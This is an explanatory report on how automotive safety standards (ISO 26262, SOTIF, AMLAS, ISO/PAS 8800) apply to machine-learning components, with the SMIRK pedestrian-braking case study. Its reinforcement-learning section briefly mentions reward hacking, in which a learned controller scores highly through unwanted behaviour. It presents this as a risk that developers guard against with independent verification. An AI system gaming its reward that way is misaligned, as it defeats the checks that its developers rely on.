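# Safety assurance standards for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

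## Why learned components need more than ordinary software safety standards

A safety-critical system is one that can injure or kill people when it behaves wrongly, such as a car's brakes or a program that screens X-rays for cancer. Engineers now build parts of these systems with machine learning (ML), training a model on examples of a task instead of writing out its rules. An ML component is a trained model together with the hardware and software on which it runs. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that the risk from the component is acceptable under the conditions in which people will use it.

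Engineers often combine two documents to assure the safety of learned components in road vehicles. ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise without any fault, and AMLAS is a University of York process for arguing that an ML component is safe. Both rely on an older approach, which the car industry has set out in ISO 26262.

### How conventional safety engineering works

ISO 26262 deals with *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011, adapting a general industrial standard to cars, and revised it in 2018. The standard is voluntary. It covers the development process, from first considering what could go wrong to the last test, but does not set a required stopping distance or detection rate.

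The process starts with hazards, which ISO 26262 defines as potential sources of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Engineers list them and rate each one on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm. A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. A rating of QM, for quality management, falls below A and means that ordinary good practice is enough. Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard, which is a top-level requirement to control the hazard and inherits its ASIL.

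Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety regulator, worked through an example with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver leaves the highway on a tightly curved ramp with the system still on. The front radar has a limited view round the bend, so the car may not slow in time and may hit the vehicle in front. The severity is in the top class. But drivers are seldom in this situation, and the standard's examples treat the loss of an assistance system as easy to control, so the result is QM. Van Eikema Hommes doubted that anyone had evidence for the controllability rating, given what aviation has learned about pilots who share control with automation. (The final ASIL could still come out higher, because engineers must take the worst of all the driving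 situations they examine.)

Engineers next refine each safety goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements for specific hardware and software. For example, one requirement might be to release the brake within 100 milliseconds when the driver presses the accelerator. A programmer can write code for that, a colleague can check the code against the requirement, and a tester can measure the delay. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements going down the left side to the code and tests going back up the right. Every test checks a requirement, and engineers can trace every safety requirement back to a hazard.

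Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the principle behind ISO 26262 as the idea that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. The ASIL sets how much rigour is enough, and developers do not have to measure how often the software fails. The first edition of the standard listed 83 software methods, such as coding guidelines, code walk-throughs and measures of how much of the code the tests have run, and recommended each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.

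At the end of development, the developers hand over a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual definition, in which a safety case sets out step by step, and backs up with evidence, why a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For conventional software, the argument mostly follows the V-model. It covers the hazards, the goals that address them, the requirements under each goal, and the reviews and tests that show the code meets those requirements.

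### Why a pedestrian detector does not fit

The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is harder to specify than the brake-release sentence. Salay and Czarnecki, building on a 2012 paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, point out that nobody can write a complete specification for it. Such a specification would define exactly one correct output for every permitted input, so it would have to state, for every possible camera image, whether the image contains a pedestrian.

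People can write partial rules for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki give a sufficient condition, which is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so anything taller is very probably something else. The two rules leave many cases undecided, including a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind another object. The sufficient condition is itself only partly specified, because software that applies it must first find legs and heads in an array of pixels, and "leg" has no complete definition either.

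The training data therefore take the place of the specification. Developers collect images, label the people in them, and let a training algorithm adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Salay and Czarnecki argue that the data are a poor substitute. A rule such as the height limit applies to every image a camera could take, while a training set covers only the images in it, and those are not guaranteed to represent real road conditions. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a representative set contains few of them. Road conditions may also change after development, so that the data no longer represent them. Training cannot serve as a check on the model either, because it only fits the model to the same examples.

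A detector can therefore miss a person even though nothing has broken and nobody has made a mistake that a reviewer could point to. The code matches its design, the processor works, the training ran as planned, and the model still gives the wrong answer for this person in this light. ISO 26262 does not cover that case. The summary of the software part in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when they work as designed. The cruise control on the exit ramp had the same problem without any machine learning, because its radar was working but could not reach far enough round the bend. Van Eikema Hommes warned in 2016 that defining hazards in terms of malfunction may miss accidents in which every component does what its designers intended.

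Cars on sale show the same pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three 2023 models towards a dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at any level of lighting when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. Those strips are meant to help human drivers recognise a moving person. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS could not say why the two cars failed, and the cause may be the camera or the braking logic rather than a trained model. The test is therefore weak evidence about learned detectors, but good evidence that emergency braking on production cars can fail to respond to a person whom a human driver would easily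 see.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) acknowledges that the gap in the detector's abilities could be called a design fault, which ISO 26262 would cover, but says the remedies are different. That seems right. A reviewer who finds a coding error can correct the line, but there is no line to correct in a network that overlooks people in reflective strips. The developers have to find out which people it overlooks, and then gather more data, change the sensors, or restrict where the system may operate.

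### How much of the old process survives

Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement to estimate how many of its methods still work for a component trained with supervised learning, that is, on examples labelled with the right answers. They assumed that ML is confined to individual components inside a conventionally designed system, so their analysis leaves out cars that learn to steer directly from camera images.

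They considered two obstacles. One is the missing specification. The other is that people cannot read a neural network the way they read code, which rules out walk-throughs and inspections and makes the results of other analyses hard to interpret. For each obstacle they calculated the share of the recommended methods that remains usable. For a given ASIL, let $T$ be all the recommended methods of one kind (verification or testing), and let $U$ be those among them that still apply. Then

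$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} w_i}{\sum_{i \in T} w_i}$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 1 if ISO 26262 recommends method $i$ at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Averaged over the four ASILs, the shares came out as follows. "Verification" here means checking the design or code against its requirements, and "testing" means running it.

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
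| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An opaque model barely affects testing, because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs. Without a specification, about half of the testing methods no longer apply, since for many tests nobody can derive the expected output. A neural pedestrian detector is opaque and lacks a specification, a combination that Salay and Czarnecki did not score. A method would have to work under both conditions, so at most about a quarter of verification methods and half of testing methods could still apply.

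These figures count methods and do not measure how much risk each one removes, so half of the methods would be worth more than that number suggests if they included the most effective tests. The figures are also dated, since they describe the 2011 edition and the tools of 2018. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an earlier paper by the same group, used a different count. It sorted the techniques for single units of software and found that about 40% did not apply to ML at all. A rule against reusing variable names, for instance, has no meaning for a trained network. The paper found fewer problems with failure analysis, because most software failures already take the form of a wrong output for some input.

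The 2018 assessment also proposes that developers use ML only where a requirement cannot be completely specified. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be completely specified and met with conventional signal processing on radar or laser data, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. Obstacle detection is not enough for an emergency brake that must stop hard for people and ignore harmless objects, because braking hard unnecessarily is itself dangerous. Where ML is unavoidable, Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, such as the height limit, and to add explicit requirements on the data.

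ISO has not since extended ISO 26262 to cover the problem. The 2018 edition of the software part remains current after a review in 2024. ISO is preparing a third edition, and its entry for Part 8 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, on supporting processes, shows a twelve-week ballot on a draft from 14 October 2026.

### SOTIF and AMLAS

A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without any fault. The committee responsible for ISO 26262 prepared it as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full international standard for all levels of driving automation in June 2022. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO names machine learning as a technology for which this matters. Carmakers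 are meant to apply both standards, with ISO 26262 covering faults.

Researchers at the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme released version 1 of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in February 2021. It consists of a six-stage process and a set of reusable argument patterns, which project teams fill in to produce a safety case for their own component. One of the researchers, Richard Hawkins, explained in the university's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) that they had found no clear and detailed assurance process to go alongside ML development. AMLAS is not specific to cars, and it concentrates on models trained with supervised learning before release. The document is free to use, and York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy now maintains it. It does not have the standing of an ISO standard.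 Hawkins and colleagues offer it "as guidance only" and say that nobody should use it in isolation, because it covers the ML component and takes the whole system's safety requirements as given.

Those patterns use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation for safety arguments that also comes from York. Before GSN, engineers wrote safety cases almost entirely as running text, which was poorly structured and hard to follow, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an impact case study from the UK's assessment of university research. A GSN diagram starts with a claim, called a goal, at the top. Below it, a strategy shows how the argument splits the goal into smaller goals, and so on down to evidence, with context and assumptions attached at the side. In the opening AMLAS pattern, the top goal is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in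 the defined environment. The strategy splits this into one argument about how the team developed the component and another about how they deployed it. An assumption beside the goal records that the allocated requirements are correct, which someone else has to show.

A safety case applies only to the environment it defines. For an automated driving function, that environment is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the function is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. For example, a safety case for using a detector in daylight does not justify using it at night.

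### SMIRK, the running example

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases, so an open one from Sweden is especially useful for seeing how SOTIF and AMLAS work in practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes SMIRK, an emergency system that brakes automatically to avoid hitting pedestrians. The research institute RISE developed it over two years with Lund University and several engineering firms. The code, images and safety case are all open, and the safety case draws on the 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

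SMIRK runs in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, on a simulated Audi A4 with a radar and one forward-facing camera. When the radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If that is below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a neural network that finds and labels objects in a single pass over the image. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then test whether the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. SMIRK brakes, with full force, only if the combined confidence is high enough. The driver remains in charge of everything else, including steering. The safety case covers the two networks and the checking logic around them, which Borg and colleagues together call the pedestrian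 recognition component.

They kept the ODD as small as they could, so that they could finish a complete safety case:

- The road is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder.
- The car drives at no more than 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic.
- There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
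- It is a clear day with the sun overhead, the headlights are off and the sensors are clean.

This list omits nearly everything that makes pedestrian detection hard on a real road, including darkness, rain, crowds and parked cars. Even so, Borg and colleagues report that the safety case was large. They also left out much of what surrounds the component. RISE states on the project's page that the team followed the 2019 version of SOTIF and assumed that the surrounding development meets ISO 26262.

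SMIRK was never meant for a real car, and RISE forbids that use. Newer detectors have long outperformed the one it uses, YOLOv5. Complete braking systems have improved too. In tests by the US motoring organisation AAA, reported by the AASHTO Journal, they avoided none of the night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2019 and 60% in 2025.

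## Dividing the work between SOTIF, AMLAS and the other automotive documents

A team that wants to put a learned pedestrian detector in a car has four main documents to use together. ISO 26262 and SOTIF concern the whole vehicle function, while AMLAS concerns only the ML component. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, concerns vehicle systems that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document, as SOTIF was in 2019. The four overlap in places, and each depends on work done under another.

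### The SOTIF loop

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. For example, if nobody at Honda or Mazda had tried reflective strips before IIHS did, a pedestrian wearing them was an unknown hazardous scenario for those companies. SOTIF work aims to shrink both hazardous areas. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the system until it handles them safely.

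The process runs from clause 5 to clause 13 of the 2022 edition. The numbers below are the clause numbers.

5. Specify the function and design the system, taking account of the weaknesses the team already knows about.
6. Identify the hazards, evaluate their risk and set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of residual risk that the project will tolerate.
7. Look for functional insufficiencies and for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, that turn them into hazardous behaviour. Judge whether the system responds to each condition acceptably.
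8. If it does not, modify the function. The team can improve the system, restrict where it operates, hand control back to the driver or make foreseeable misuse less likely. It then updates the specification.
9. Plan the verification and validation, including the tests that will supply the evidence.
10. Test the known scenarios, checking the sensors, the planning algorithms and the actuators (such as the brakes) as well as the integrated system.
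11. Estimate the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet.
12. Weigh the evidence and recommend for or against release.
13. Watch the cars in use and resolve the problems that appear. ISO added this clause in 2022.

The steps do not always run in order. In the simplified diagram by Borg and colleagues, a team that finds an unacceptable risk may have to go back and modify the function after analysing triggering conditions, after testing known scenarios or after searching for unknown ones. A hazardous scenario found in that search then counts as known, so the team has to deal with it and test again.

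### The AMLAS stages

ISO put its guidance on machine learning in an annex, and none of these nine clauses specifically covers collecting training images or choosing between trained models. AMLAS covers that work in detail, in six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument and also produces other documents, data sets or software, which AMLAS calls artefacts.

| AMLAS stage | What the team does | Artefacts produced, apart from the argument |
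|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements fall on the ML component | Allocated safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into requirements on the model | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Specifies, gathers and checks the data | Data requirements; their justification; development data; internal test data; verification data; data generation log; data validation results |
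| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Development log; the model; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently on data that played no part in training | Verification results; verification log |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system and tests the whole | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results |

The right-hand column holds 17 artefacts. Five more are inputs that no stage produces: the system safety requirements, the descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the ML component, and the scenarios for the integration tests. The six blank argument patterns, one for each stage, and the six finished arguments bring the total to 34.

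Seven of the 17 come from the data stage, which makes sense if the data stand in for a specification. The data also need storage space. The SMIRK data set is 185 GB, and none of the project's partners volunteered to host it long term, though the non-profit AI Sweden eventually agreed to.

Like SOTIF, AMLAS is iterative. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to meet its requirements under some conditions during verification. The team may then have to retrain the model, revisit the data or reconsider the requirements.

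### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) overlaps substantially with AMLAS. It adapts ISO 26262 to faults in an AI system and extends SOTIF to the system's functional insufficiencies, so a team can address both kinds of risk in one process. It also contains a model of how errors arise in an AI system and lead to harm, which developers use to derive safety requirements and choose measures to reduce the risk.

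ISO/PAS 8800 applies more widely than SOTIF, which is for functions that need sensors and complex processing to understand the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, which falls outside SOTIF but inside ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates how much charge a battery has left, combined ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 only. According to the paper, a system with complex sensors needs SOTIF as well. An emergency brake with a radar and a camera, such as SMIRK, would therefore need all three if someone developed it for the road today.

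The table below matches the documents task by task, but only approximately, because they divide the work at different points. "Input" means the team has to bring the result from elsewhere.

| Task | SOTIF clause | AMLAS stage | ISO/PAS 8800 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the safety work | (clause 4) | – | 7 |
| Specify the vehicle function | 5 | Input | Input |
| Identify vehicle hazards and set the acceptable risk | 6 | Input | Input |
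| Find weaknesses and what triggers them | 7 | 6 (log of errors) | 13 |
| Change the design | 8 | Repeat earlier stages | 10 |
| Derive requirements on the model | – | 1, 2 | 9 |
| Specify, gather and check the data | – | 3 | 11 |
| Build and select the model | – | 4 | 10 |
| Plan the tests | 9 | 3, 5 | 12 |
| Test against requirements and known scenarios | 10 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 |
| Estimate the risk from unknown scenarios | 11 | – | 12 (AI system only) |
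| Make the safety argument | 12 | All six | 8 |
| Decide on release | 12 | – | – |
| Monitor and correct after release | 13 | – | 14 |

Only SOTIF covers the hazards of the vehicle as a whole, including those caused by drivers who misuse or misunderstand a function. It is also the only one with a step for estimating the remaining risk from road situations that nobody foresaw. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 has a related requirement for the model itself, that developers generate artificial rare scenarios to expose gaps in the data and the model. None of the three covers attacks on the vehicle's software, for which ISO points to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

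AMLAS gives the most detailed support for writing the argument. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example argument in an annex, but AMLAS provides an argument pattern for every stage, so a team can write each part while producing the evidence for it.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers more of what happens to a model after release than the other documents do. Clause 14 includes retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying the model, while AMLAS has no stage for this period. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends deriving requirements from several sources, including insufficiencies identified in operation. Clause 15 covers confidence in the software tools that developers use to build and train models.

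AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 both call for data requirements, test results and an argument, so using them together duplicates some paperwork. A carmaker would probably treat ISO/PAS 8800 as the list of what an assessor will ask for and AMLAS as a way to organise the answers. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes ISO/PAS 8800 as setting out what developers must achieve but not how to verify it.

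### Where an error can pass from one document to the next

A project plan most easily goes wrong at the entries marked "Input". For a car, the SOTIF and ISO 26262 work supplies the system safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given. Assumption A1.1 is that the requirements allocated to the ML component are correct, and Hawkins and colleagues assign its proof to the safety case for the overall system.

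SMIRK's only system safety requirement is to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The words "only if" guard against needless braking. If the team had overlooked that hazard and written just "if", the ML safety requirements, data and tests would have dealt only with finding pedestrians. A detector that also reacted to traffic cones could have met every requirement, and the team could have filled in all 34 artefacts correctly.

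The later checks in AMLAS would not reliably catch this. In stage 2 the team validates the ML safety requirements against the allocated requirements, the design and the environment. This can expose ML safety requirements that misstate the allocated ones, but not necessarily a mistake in the allocated requirements themselves. In stage 6 the team tests the integrated system against the system safety requirements, which contain the same mistake. A tester might notice the car braking for a cone, but under the project's requirements that would not be a failure.

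AMLAS does state A1.1 explicitly, so an assessor who reads it knows which evidence to ask for. A project plan should name the person who supplies that evidence, most of which comes from clauses 6 and 7 of SOTIF. (York also publishes guidance called SACE for the safety case of a complete autonomous system.) Searching for unknown scenarios and monitoring cars in use may also reveal the mistake, provided the people doing this work look for any harmful behaviour and do not just recheck the requirements.

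ISO/PAS 8800 has the same weak point. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver must take over when asked. If that is right, a Level 3 project can follow ISO/PAS 8800 closely and still have no sound basis for its target error rate.

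The two older standards rely on each other in a similar way. According to ISO, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe, while SOTIF assumes that the team has dealt with faults under ISO 26262. Someone has to check that all of these assumptions hold at once, and a team may miss this check if it hands each document to a different department.

### How the SMIRK team combined the two processes

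Borg and colleagues first built prototypes to understand the problem, then brought in SOTIF and AMLAS and wrote an initial set of system requirements. People from every organisation represented on the paper then took part in a workshop to identify and rate the hazards. The main development began after the workshop, in rounds that followed the SOTIF and AMLAS loops at the same time. This order was more or less forced, because AMLAS needs system safety requirements as input and the team got its requirements from SOTIF.

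Once the software worked and the requirements were stable, reviewers active in automotive research and development formally inspected the system requirements and the data specification. They read the documents individually, met to compare findings, and later checked the corrections. The inspections produced two of the AMLAS artefacts, the validation results for the ML safety requirements and the justification of the data requirements. When later testing exposed limitations, the team modified the function, as SOTIF prescribes.

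Borg and colleagues concluded that SOTIF and AMLAS are "compatible and complementary". Both processes are iterative, which suits ML development. SOTIF covered the whole system, including the sensors and the brakes, while AMLAS specified which evidence to produce for the ML component. The industrial partners also valued being able to start with a prototype and adopt both processes later without losing what they had learned from it.

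This result comes from one small project and was reported by the people who ran it, who had expected it from reading the documents beforehand. They also had unusually good help. The developers of AMLAS gave them a workshop, RISE takes part in the standardisation work, and the person who initiated SOTIF belongs to their research network. A parts supplier without those contacts might find it harder to combine SOTIF and AMLAS. SMIRK also did not reach the stage after release, where the processes differ most, and the 2019 version of SOTIF had no clause on operation.

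### The alternative of putting everything into ISO 26262

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) wanted to avoid dividing the work. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, they proposed putting the ML work into the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, which the standard calls work products. They argued that a separate standard would take a great deal of effort and might duplicate or contradict the existing ones, whereas carmakers had used ISO 26262 since 2011. They also thought ISO 26262 left enough room for interpretation to add methods for ML.

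The example system keeps a car in its lane on a dry motorway in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The hazard analysis includes the case in which no part has failed but the model misreads the lane because of its own limitations. The software safety requirements cover the images and labels as well as the model. The plan calls for two different learned detectors, each with its own camera, and a vote between them. The safety analysis finds that both networks have a similar design and learned from the same data, so they could make the same mistake on the same image. It recommends replacing one of them.

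Henriksson and others had suggested treating the ML component as a single unit of software within ISO 26262. Radlak and colleagues rejected this because it brings in the ML engineers too late. By the time a project reaches software development, someone has already chosen the sensors and processors. Two independent networks, for instance, may need two graphics processors that the hardware design does not include.

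The proposal's main attraction is that a team can trace a wrong label in the data back to a vehicle hazard within one set of documents, with no handover where an assumption like A1.1 could go unchecked. It is weaker in the search for unknown scenarios, because its road tests have to take account of the "known ML limitations", while clause 11 of SOTIF is about the limitations nobody knows yet. Radlak and colleagues had not tried the scheme on a real development project, and they called it preliminary, for use until someone wrote a dedicated standard.

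ISO wrote separate documents, but ISO/PAS 8800 still adapts clauses of ISO 26262 where possible, and one of its annexes describes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. The argument for involving ML engineers early applies whichever documents a project uses.

### Models that learn by trial and error

AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving a score, called a reward, for the results. This version, AMLAS-RL, also comes from York.

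The first stage stays the same. Stage 3 changes the most, because a reinforcement learner gathers its own experience and there is no labelled data set to prepare. Instead, the team writes separate plans for training, internal tests and verification. An independent group writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, as with verification data in AMLAS. A simulator used for training must meet the AMLAS standards for data, so it must reproduce the real physics accurately and cover the whole operating environment.

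In stage 4 the developers record the reward formula in their log, because a badly chosen one can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the software earns a high score through behaviour nobody wanted. The verifiers therefore measure safety directly rather than rely on the score. In stage 6 the log of erroneous behaviour covers sequences of actions, since a move that looks harmless can lead to a crash several steps later.

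Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay out of eight unsafe zones as much as possible. The developers tested it first, and the verifiers then tested it from random starting positions and from positions close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 runs) | Random starts (500 runs) | Starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
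|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before its energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to stage 3 to reconsider the plans. The developers' own test had found nothing wrong, which supports the case for independent verification.

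The example also shows that a pass is easy to overinterpret. With 1,000 runs, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the vehicle reaches 60%. Similarly, a rate of 57.6% in 250 runs does not prove that the vehicle falls short. The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit for every trip, but the tests report an average, and many trips could exceed 20 steps even if the average is 15.5. A real safety case would need a confidence level for the rates and a count of the trips that broke the limit.

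AMLAS-RL has not yet been tested on a physical vehicle, although Imrie and colleagues plan a test with a wheeled robot. They also mention a safety case that builds on AMLAS and SMIRK for a reinforcement-learning controller on the QCar, a physical research platform. The QCar team applied only three AMLAS stages, and did so after the component already existed.

### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering and braking, with no separate pedestrian detector in between. Radlak and colleagues excluded such models, as did Salay and Czarnecki. The vehicle in the AMLAS-RL example uses a similar but simpler network, which turns distance readings directly into wheel speeds.

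Imrie and colleagues found that the more control a learned component has, the more its safety requirements overlap with those of the whole system. Their network had complete control, so the two sets were identical and stage 2 had nothing to translate. The same should hold for a car driven end to end by a learned model. This removes the risk of mistranslating vehicle requirements into model requirements, but it doesn't change A1.1, because the vehicle requirements can still be wrong.

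End-to-end models are harder to test. The SMIRK team could run its detector on more than 200,000 separate images and count the pedestrians it missed. An end-to-end model may not output pedestrian detections, so testers have to judge whether the car drove safely over a whole sequence. Each sequence takes longer to run than a single image, and a bad outcome does not reveal whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and responded badly. Teams can still use the rest of AMLAS, such as controls on the data and independent verification, with driving sequences in place of labelled images.

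A component-by-component process is more useful if the designers add a second, independent system that can override the model. Imrie and colleagues suggest one such system, a shield that replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe. Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional backup may reduce what the team has to prove about the learned component. That backup could be the conventional obstacle detection that Salay and Czarnecki favour, but a shield that has to tell people from harmless objects probably needs a learned detector with its own safety case.

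### Revisions under way

ISO is revising SOTIF, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. *Road vehicles* (2025), an entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the SOTIF project to 14 October 2025. The second edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and a committee draft and a wider ballot normally follow before publication. ISO's draft scope keeps the current division of work, leaving faults to ISO 26262 and excluding cyberattacks. Projects will keep using the 2022 text until the new edition appears.

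ISO plans to replace the provisional ISO/PAS 8800 with a series of full international standards, and it registered two parts on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and the safety life cycle. In March 2026, ISO changed the status of an earlier proposal for another provisional specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), to the code it uses for abandoned proposals.

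The general requirements in the new Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Teams with a learned detector may therefore wait longest for the part most relevant to them. Meanwhile, the working group behind ISO/PAS 8800 has started a technical report on applying the specification to automotive use cases, which DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists as starting on 2 June 2026.

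## Finding the hazards and the conditions that trigger them

A SOTIF team first works out how the car as a whole could hurt someone (clause 6), then looks for the conditions in which that would happen (clause 7). This search is harder than a search for faults, because an engineer can go through a parts list and ask how each part might break, but nobody has a list of everything that might appear in front of a camera.

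### From a limitation to an injury

ISO 21448 models an injury without a fault as a chain of events. Suppose a car with a learned pedestrian detector brakes for a traffic cone:

1. The detector has a functional insufficiency: it sometimes confuses upright objects with people.
2. A triggering condition occurs when the car approaches a cone in its lane.
3. The car behaves hazardously by braking hard with nobody in its path.
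4. Another car is following closely, so its occupants are exposed to the hazard.
5. Nobody regains control. The first driver cannot cancel the braking and the second cannot stop in time.
6. The collision injures someone.

Breaking any link prevents the injury. With no car behind, the same mistake may be only a nuisance.

The insufficiency can also be a gap in the specification. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard gives the example of a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs. SMIRK has a similar gap because Borg and colleagues limited its requirements to upright pedestrians, so it is not designed to recognise someone sitting or lying on the road. Yet their summary of the ODD allows a stationary pedestrian in any posture, so better accuracy on upright people would not close the gap.

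A driver who wrongly believes a function is switched on can directly cause hazardous behaviour. An inattentive driver removes a later safeguard, because nobody is ready to correct the car's mistake.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) refine the model in *STEAM & MoSAFE* by looking at sequences of errors instead of single ones. SMIRK's camera delivers ten images a second, and at 70 km/h the car covers about 2 metres between images. Missing a pedestrian in one image therefore matters little, but if the system misses the same person for a full second, the car travels 19 metres in that time.

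### The four scenario areas

The standard numbers its four groups of scenarios as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The team shrinks area 2 by changing the function to handle a scenario safely or by changing the ODD to exclude it. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, so a growing list of known problems early in a project may mean that the search is working. The team cannot tell from the length of the list how many hazardous scenarios remain in area 3.

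Retraining can also make a safe scenario hazardous, because the new network may fail on images that the previous version handled. The team therefore has to retest area 1 after each change.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) gives input unlike the training data as an example of an unknown hazard for machine learning, and input from outside the ODD as an example of a known one. These examples do not define the two hazardous areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) applies all four areas to scenarios inside the ODD. A network can also misread an image that closely resembles its training data, and a team that searched only for unfamiliar images would miss those failures.

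### SMIRK's two hazards

The SMIRK workshop identified two categories of hazard: missed pedestrians, where the system fails to start braking for a person, and ghost braking, where it brakes when it should not.

| Hazard | Severity | Can the driver control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high, with a high risk of death | Yes, by braking |
| Ghost braking | High, and possibly fatal | Almost never |

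Borg and colleagues decided that the ML component had to address both missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking. Reducing one tends to increase the other, since a detector that needs less evidence to report a person will miss fewer pedestrians but make the car brake for more cones.

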